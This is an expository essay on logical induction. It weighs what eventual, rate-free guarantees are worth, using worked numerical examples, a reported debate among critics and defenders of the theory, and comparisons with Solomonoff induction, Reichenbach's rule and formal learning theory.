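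| Allowance for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$ | Overestimate per round after 1,000 rounds, at most | After a million rounds, at most | Round in which the tenth hypothesis first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(n\,i^2)$ | 0.012 | 0.000024 | About $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ | 0.10 | 0.0033 | About 430 |

Both agents satisfy the criterion. The agent with the larger allowance tests the better hypothesis about $3 \times 10^{14}$ times sooner, but has a weaker bound on overestimates. A designer can work out this trade-off before running the agent, but only from the details of the auction.

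### Putting a number into the criterion

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends improving the theory of logical induction in this direction. It notes that the theory doesn't provide "effective estimates of how much computation the reasoner will need" for particular tasks.

A quantitative version of the logical induction criterion would have to specify how much each trader may win. The same cap cannot apply to all traders, because a trader can store the answers to self-referential sentences in its program and double its money on each one. The cap must therefore grow roughly in proportion to $2^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of the trader's program in bits. The criterion must also fix a programming language, since the same trader may need 100 bits in one language and 300 in another.

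The traders' running time needs an exact limit as well. "Polynomial in $n$" places no restriction on the first 1,000 days, because for any program, some polynomial exceeds its running time over a finite period. Finally, the definition must specify when a trader may begin and how much it may risk.

With these choices, a criterion might apply to any trader whose program has $\ell$ bits and takes at most $n^2$ steps on day $n$, and which trades only from day $\ell$ onwards and always keeps its plausible worth above −1 dollar. The criterion would require that the trader's plausible worth never reach $6 \cdot 2^\ell$ dollars.

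The version of LIA that weights traders by program length meets this criterion if it runs each program for $n^2$ steps on day $n$. Its cap for a budget of one dollar is exactly $3 \cdot 2^{\ell+1} = 6 \cdot 2^\ell$.

Unlike the original criterion, this one would give deadlines for every market that meets it. Suppose a theorem φ has a proof by day $s$, and a 100-bit program can buy $2^n$ shares of φ on each day $n$ from then on. The cap implies

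$$1 - P_n(\varphi) < 6 \cdot 2^{100-n},$$

so the price of φ stays above 0.9 from day $s$ or day 106, whichever is later. A market that posts zeros for its first $10^{100}$ days would fail the test if φ is "1+1=2" and its proof appears early. The new criterion therefore loses closure under finite perturbations, the property that let us spoil the first $N$ days of any logical inductor.

The deadline still depends on $s$, so it doesn't help someone who needs a good price before the proof arrives. On a diagonal of theorems, the cap limits how many confirmed purchases a reinvesting trader can make at 90 cents or less, but slow proofs can still spread those purchases over times that grow like a tower of exponents, as in LIA.

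This criterion also measures time only in days, so it would not supply the estimates of computation that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* calls for. To supply them, the definition would have to limit the operations the market may use each day. That limit would probably have to be higher than the limit for a single trader. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their agents: except in trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable in time of order $g(t)$ cannot run in time of order $g(t)$.

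## Judging what an eventual guarantee is worth

The proofs allow a logical inductor to post useless prices for $10^{100}$ days, and readers disagree about how much this matters. In 2017 Tarn Fletcher posted a link to a critical Tumblr essay, and a long argument followed in the comments under *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. Rob, who wrote the essay, argued that the criterion is too weak to pick out good forecasters. Alex, a commenter, added that uncomputable convergence is an especially bad sign. Kosoy defended the theory.

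### When a limit theorem is encouraging

Kosoy's first reply was that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic too. If an algorithm's running time grows in proportion to $n^2$, a programmer can make it take an extra century on every input shorter than 1,000 symbols without changing that growth rate. The standard way of classifying algorithms therefore allows poor performance on short inputs, just as the logical induction criterion allows poor performance early on.

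Alex answered that an asymptotic result is encouraging only if good finite behaviour usually comes with it. An algorithm that takes time $n^{12}$ is encouraging because someone may well find a practical one, but an exponential-time algorithm isn't if the problem provably has no polynomial-time solution. Alex compared logical induction to the exponential-time case, with the obstacle being computability instead of speed, because no program can compute when its prices will settle.

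Alex also offered the closer analogy of a program that answers yes-or-no questions quickly but is right only slightly more than half the time. A majority vote over enough runs gives the right answer. But if the margin over one half is $2^{-100}$, the vote needs about $2^{200}$ runs. Similarly, someone might find a way to approximate one day of logical induction with little compute and still never be able to run enough days.

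Uncomputable settling times are weaker evidence than this suggests. Every program whose prices tend to 1 for theorems and to 0 for refutable sentences has them, so they give no reason to prefer another forecaster that learns the truth in this way. They also concern only the worst sentences. Known programs for checking whether a logical formula has a solution take exponential time on some formulas, yet engineers routinely use them on formulas with millions of variables. But engineers trust those programs because they have run them, and LIA can't build a similar record when even ten sentences require a search through about $10^{30}$ price lists. So Alex's more modest conclusion still holds. The limit theorems alone give little reason to expect good prices in a reasonable time.

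Kosoy's favourite precedent, a central theorem of statistical learning, supports the critics' case. It concerns the rule "choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample", which works for any class whose *VC dimension* $d$, a measure of how varied its hypotheses are, is finite. Following the rule exactly is intractable for neural networks, so engineers use gradient descent instead, and Kosoy expected logical induction to have similar practical substitutes. But the theorem also gives a sufficient amount of data. For a fixed level of confidence, a sample of size proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$ brings the error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The only obstacle to using that rule is computation, whereas the logical induction criterion bounds neither the computation nor the number of days.

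### A classic theorem without a rate

Kosoy's other precedent, the well-known theorem on the *merging of opinions*, holds up better. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a forecaster gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, then with probability 1 the forecaster's predictions about the entire future approach the correct ones. Their theorem has no convergence rate either.

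This guarantee can hold even when the expected number of bad forecasts is infinite. Suppose a machine breaks down exactly once. If it is still running at the start of day $n$, the true chance that it breaks that day is $1/(n+1)$. A forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of a breakdown every day until it happens, and afterwards correctly predicts no more breakdowns. The theorem applies, since the machine is certain to break eventually and the forecaster doesn't rule out any date for the breakdown. But the chance that the machine is still running after $n$ days is $1/(n+1)$, and these chances add up to infinity. The expected number of days before the breakdown is therefore infinite, and so is the expected number of bad forecasts.

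A stronger assumption gives the same bound as in a Kelly market. If the forecaster is a mixture that gives the true distribution a starting weight of $w$, its expected regret in log loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate because its assumption is weaker. Similarly, assuming that a forecaster satisfies the logical induction criterion is weaker than assuming that it runs LIA, whose weights cap traders' winnings.

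Kosoy called rates a proper subject for later work and guessed that the total error of a forecaster using incomplete models would have a bound that depends on the prior weight of the true model. Kosoy acknowledged that such a bound would not show when the forecaster would converge. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 bound has this form, but it requires an answer after every round.

### One trader at a time

Rob's main complaint was that the theory proves its results *pointwise*, meaning separately for each trader. The criterion establishes that each trader eventually stops profiting, but not how soon. To conclude that many good properties hold on the same day, we would need to know how soon each one starts to hold.

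On any day $N$, LIA gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so some theorem has a price of 0. Provability induction covers the sequence that has this theorem in position $N$ and "1+1=2" in every other position, yet the price of the sequence's $N$th theorem on day $N$ is 0. Such a sequence exists for every $N$, so there is no day after which the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ is close to 1 for every such sequence.

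Kosoy replied that convergence can't be uniform and shouldn't be. If two models first differ on day one million, no evidence from before that day can separate them. People also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones. Lu later proved a precise version for yes-or-no questions: for some classes of hypotheses, a learner can make only finitely many errors on each hypothesis, but no single limit on the number of errors holds for all of them.

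Another participant thought the pointwise guarantee was already "pretty good", because a single trader can enforce the laws of probability on a growing set of sentences, look for proofs in several ways, and bet on many statistical patterns at once. The resulting properties then all hold together from some day onwards. This answers part of Rob's objection, though the day is still unspecified.

Rob was not persuaded, and argued that a framework describes the problem at the wrong level of detail if it proves something too weak and rules out the obvious strengthening. The obvious strengthening here, one cap for all traders, is impossible. But a cap that grows with the length of a trader's program is possible, and the participant who defended the pointwise guarantee suggested looking for a limit of that kind.

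### Newton's method and a list of fractions

Convergence alone can be a very poor guide to quality. Rob illustrated this with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess using the function's slope, while the other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both come as close as you like to the answer.

Starting from 1, Newton's method for solving $x^2-2=0$ takes four steps to reach 665,857/470,832, which approximates the square root of 2 with an error of less than two parts in a trillion. Trying the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of increasing denominator takes about 67 billion fractions to get that close. A worse order could make the search arbitrarily long.

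Kosoy answered that convergence is trivial to achieve for equations, whereas showing that a computable market could meet the logical induction criterion took real work. Kosoy also found the list of fractions more contrived than LIA's list of traders, but admitted that this was a matter of taste.

Rob then imagined an LIA that stops admitting traders after some number too large to write in ordinary notation. The theorems about logical inductors would no longer apply to it, but its prices would not change within anyone's lifetime. Kosoy pointed out that the shortened algorithm would still protect against every trader on its list, and that provability induction for one sequence and one tolerance needs only one trader. The caps on winnings support Kosoy's point, since removing later traders leaves the caps on earlier ones in place. They also support Rob's, because this protection comes from the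 list and its weights, not from the criterion.

By the end, Rob and Kosoy agreed on a good deal. Rob thought that results about a particular good ordering of traders would determine whether methods like LIA work in practice, and Kosoy had proposed ordering traders by program length. The algorithm meets the criterion with either LIA's list or weights based on program length, but the choice greatly affects how much a trader can buy. A 100-bit trader at place $10^{30}$ in LIA's list could make about $7 \times 10^{30}$ confirmed purchases at 90 cents or less, even while reinvesting. With weights based on program length, it could make at most 746.

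### Perfect prices that fail the test

Rob also raised the possibility, without calling it likely, that good or fast forecasting might require violating the criterion. One market with excellent prices does violate it, although no program could run it. This market posts the limiting prices of a logical inductor from day 1 and never changes them. It prices every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0 from the start, and it prices each digit of π correctly, however late the digit comes.

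A trader can still exploit this market. Let $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ be sentences that the axioms leave completely open, like the results of coin flips that the theory doesn't cover. The trader buys one share of $b_1$ or of "not $b_1$", whichever is cheaper, for at most 50 cents. It then buys a share of that claim combined with either $b_2$ or "not $b_2$", again whichever is cheaper. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so this second share costs at most 25 cents, the next at most 12.5 cents, and so on.

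All the shares together cost at most a dollar. In the truth assignment where every chosen claim is true, a thousand shares are worth a thousand dollars, and the axioms never rule that assignment out. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader makes close comparisons more finely as the days pass. It can resell any share it regrets at cost, because these prices never move.)

So the criterion does not rank markets by accuracy. A market that is right about every provable and refutable sentence from the first day can fail it because of bets that will never pay out, while a market that is wrong about "1+1=2" for $10^{100}$ days can satisfy it.

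### Does the comparison with Solomonoff hold?

Garrabrant and colleagues defended their impractical algorithm with a comparison to Solomonoff's theory. The comparison looks weak at first, because Solomonoff's predictor has an explicit bound on its total expected error and the logical induction criterion does not.

But the right comparison for Solomonoff's predictor is LIA, not the criterion. LIA does have numerical limits, and a computer can run it, at least in principle. The criterion is comparable to the requirement that a predictor eventually match every computable source, which also allows a bad start. A predictor that is off by one half for its first million rounds and then copies Solomonoff's can still meet that requirement. Its total squared error over those rounds is 250,000, while the bound for Solomonoff's predictor on a source with a 1,000-bit program is 347.

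Solomonoff's bound also doesn't cover partial patterns, which are most of what logical induction learns. The bound assumes that some program computes the probabilities of the entire sequence, but often only part of a sequence follows a pattern. For example, every second bit may repeat the one before while the rest follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns deterministic patterns of this kind, but they left the rate of convergence open.

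Solomonoff induction and logical induction also differ in how the choice of programming language affects them. If a 300-bit program translates one language into another, changing languages raises Solomonoff's bound by at most about 104. Kosoy did not know whether logical inductors based on different languages would have similar prices. With weights based on program length, an extra 300 bits multiplies a trader's cap by $2^{300}$, which lets a reinvesting trader make about 2,200 more confirmed purchases at 90 cents or less. That increase is tolerable, but the translation may also slow the trader so much that it exceeds its time limit.

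The other half of the defence is a prediction that logical induction will influence practical methods, as Solomonoff's theory did. Even the participant who defended pointwise guarantees doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because searching for fixed points takes so much computation. The theory might still shape how people think about the problem, but that is a smaller claim than the comparison with Solomonoff's theory suggests.

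### Reichenbach's rule and the short run

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before logical induction. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach defended the rule of estimating how often something happens in the long run by how often it has happened so far. He argued that if the frequency has a limit, the rule's estimates will eventually converge to it, and if there is no limit, no rule can find one. He did not try to prove that nature is regular.

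The trouble is that countless other rules also find the limit. Rudolf Carnap described a whole family of them in 1952. After $m$ heads in $n$ tosses, the rule with parameter λ estimates the frequency of heads as

$$\frac{m + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is Reichenbach's rule. A larger λ keeps the estimate near one half for longer. The table assumes that heads make up 70 per cent of the tosses at every stage.

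| λ | Estimate after 1,000 tosses | Tosses until the estimate is within 0.01 of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7000 | At once |
| 2 | 0.6996 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 0.6000 | 19,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5002 | 19,000,000 |

Wesley Salmon, who was sympathetic to Reichenbach, pointed out that for any sample and any estimate you choose, some convergent rule gives that estimate from that sample. Reichenbach's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one estimate over another after 1,000 tosses. The spoiled logical inductor illustrates the same objection, with prices in place of frequencies.

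Salmon tried to rule out more candidates by adding requirements, such as that an estimate should not depend on the language used to describe the evidence. Weighting traders by length raises the same difficulty, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

Logical induction guarantees much more than Reichenbach's rule. Its guarantee covers every pattern that an efficient trader could profit from forever, and it requires good prices for theorems before they are proved. But this doesn't answer Salmon's objection, which applies to any guarantee that excludes a finite initial period.

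### Counting changes of mind

One answer to the objection is to judge methods by more than whether they converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes the study of how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions. It lists Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly among the philosophers who developed the field. Kelly and Oliver Schulte, among others, proposed ranking methods by how often they may have to change their conclusions in the worst case.

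Schulte applied this to a famous puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald seen so far is green, but either all emeralds are green or, after some point, all the later ones are blue. A method that predicts "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then predicts blue from that point on, changes its prediction at most once. A method that starts by predicting a switch at the hundredth emerald may have to change twice. If the hundredth is green, the method must eventually change to "all green", because that may be the truth, and a later blue emerald would force a second change. Both methods converge to the truth, but the first makes fewer changes in the worst case.

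We can rank forecasters of "program M halts" in the same way, by how often they might change their minds. Someone who says "no" until M stops changes their mind at most once. Someone who starts with "yes" must eventually switch to "no" in case M runs for ever, and may then have to switch back. This ranking favours a forecaster who keeps every price at 0 until a proof appears, even though logical induction seems more interesting than that forecaster. LIA's price can cross 50 cents many times, and may even end on the wrong side if the theory can't settle whether M halts.

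Counting changes of mind therefore favors cautious methods and doesn't measure how early a method predicts theorems. It also doesn't limit how late a change can come, since the one change of mind about M happens whenever M halts.

A method could also give no answer for $10^{100}$ days without using up any changes of mind. Schulte therefore also requires that no other method converge at least as early on every possible sequence of observations and earlier on some. A version of this requirement for markets, comparing settling times on provable and refutable sentences, rules out a market that prices everything at 50 cents for $10^{100}$ days and then copies LIA. LIA never settles later than that market, and it settles "1+1=2" much earlier if the proof comes early. The requirement does not rule out a market that prices everything at zero for those days instead, because that market is right about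 every refutable sentence during that time and may settle some of them before LIA does.

### Which uses need a date

A practical way to check whether some use of logical induction needs a finite-time guarantee is to replace the inductor with one that assigns probability 0 to every sentence for its first $10^{100}$ days. If the argument for that use still works, an eventual guarantee is enough.

| Use | Does it survive the replacement? | What it needs |
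|---|---|---|
| Showing that one computable reasoner can have a set of properties | Yes | A single example |
| Modelling how a reasoner can trust its later beliefs | Yes | A theorem about the limit |
| Making many small bets with prompt answers | No | A limit on the number of errors |
| Making one important decision | No | A bound for that sentence on that day |
| Relying on a system from its first day | No | Bounds that hold from the start |

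An eventual guarantee is most clearly valuable as an existence proof. Before 2016 it was unclear whether a single program could learn to follow the laws of probability, predict theorems ahead of their proofs and assign sensible probabilities to statements about itself. A logical inductor shows that one can, even if it takes $10^{100}$ days to do any of these things.

Self-trust is similar. Garrabrant and colleagues proved, roughly, that a logical inductor comes to expect its later prices to be reliable. For example, in the long run, its current prices give φ a probability of at least about 80 per cent, conditional on the price of φ being above 80 cents on a given later day. The theorem is enough for someone who wants to know whether a reasoner can consistently trust its future self. But someone about to hand control to the later version of a particular reasoner needs to know that this trust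 is already justified on the day of the handover, and the theorem gives no date by which it will be.

Small repeated bets fall in between. Suppose a firm loses at most a dollar whenever LIA prices a theorem at 90 cents or less, and each proof arrives before the next theorem. If the relevant reinvesting trader is in tenth place, LIA makes at most nine such errors before the trader joins and 91 after. The firm therefore loses at most \$100 in total, whenever the errors come. If the proofs are slow, LIA can make far more errors, and the firm can lose more than \$100.

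Even a small limit on total errors doesn't help with a single important decision, because that decision might depend on one of the errors. For example, an engineer who must decide on day 1,000 whether to trust an unproved claim about a bridge gets no help from a bound of 100 errors over all time. The engineer doesn't need the program's probability for the claim if the decision can wait for a proof. Otherwise, the engineer has to judge that probability by other evidence, such as how well the program has done on similar claims that people have since settled.
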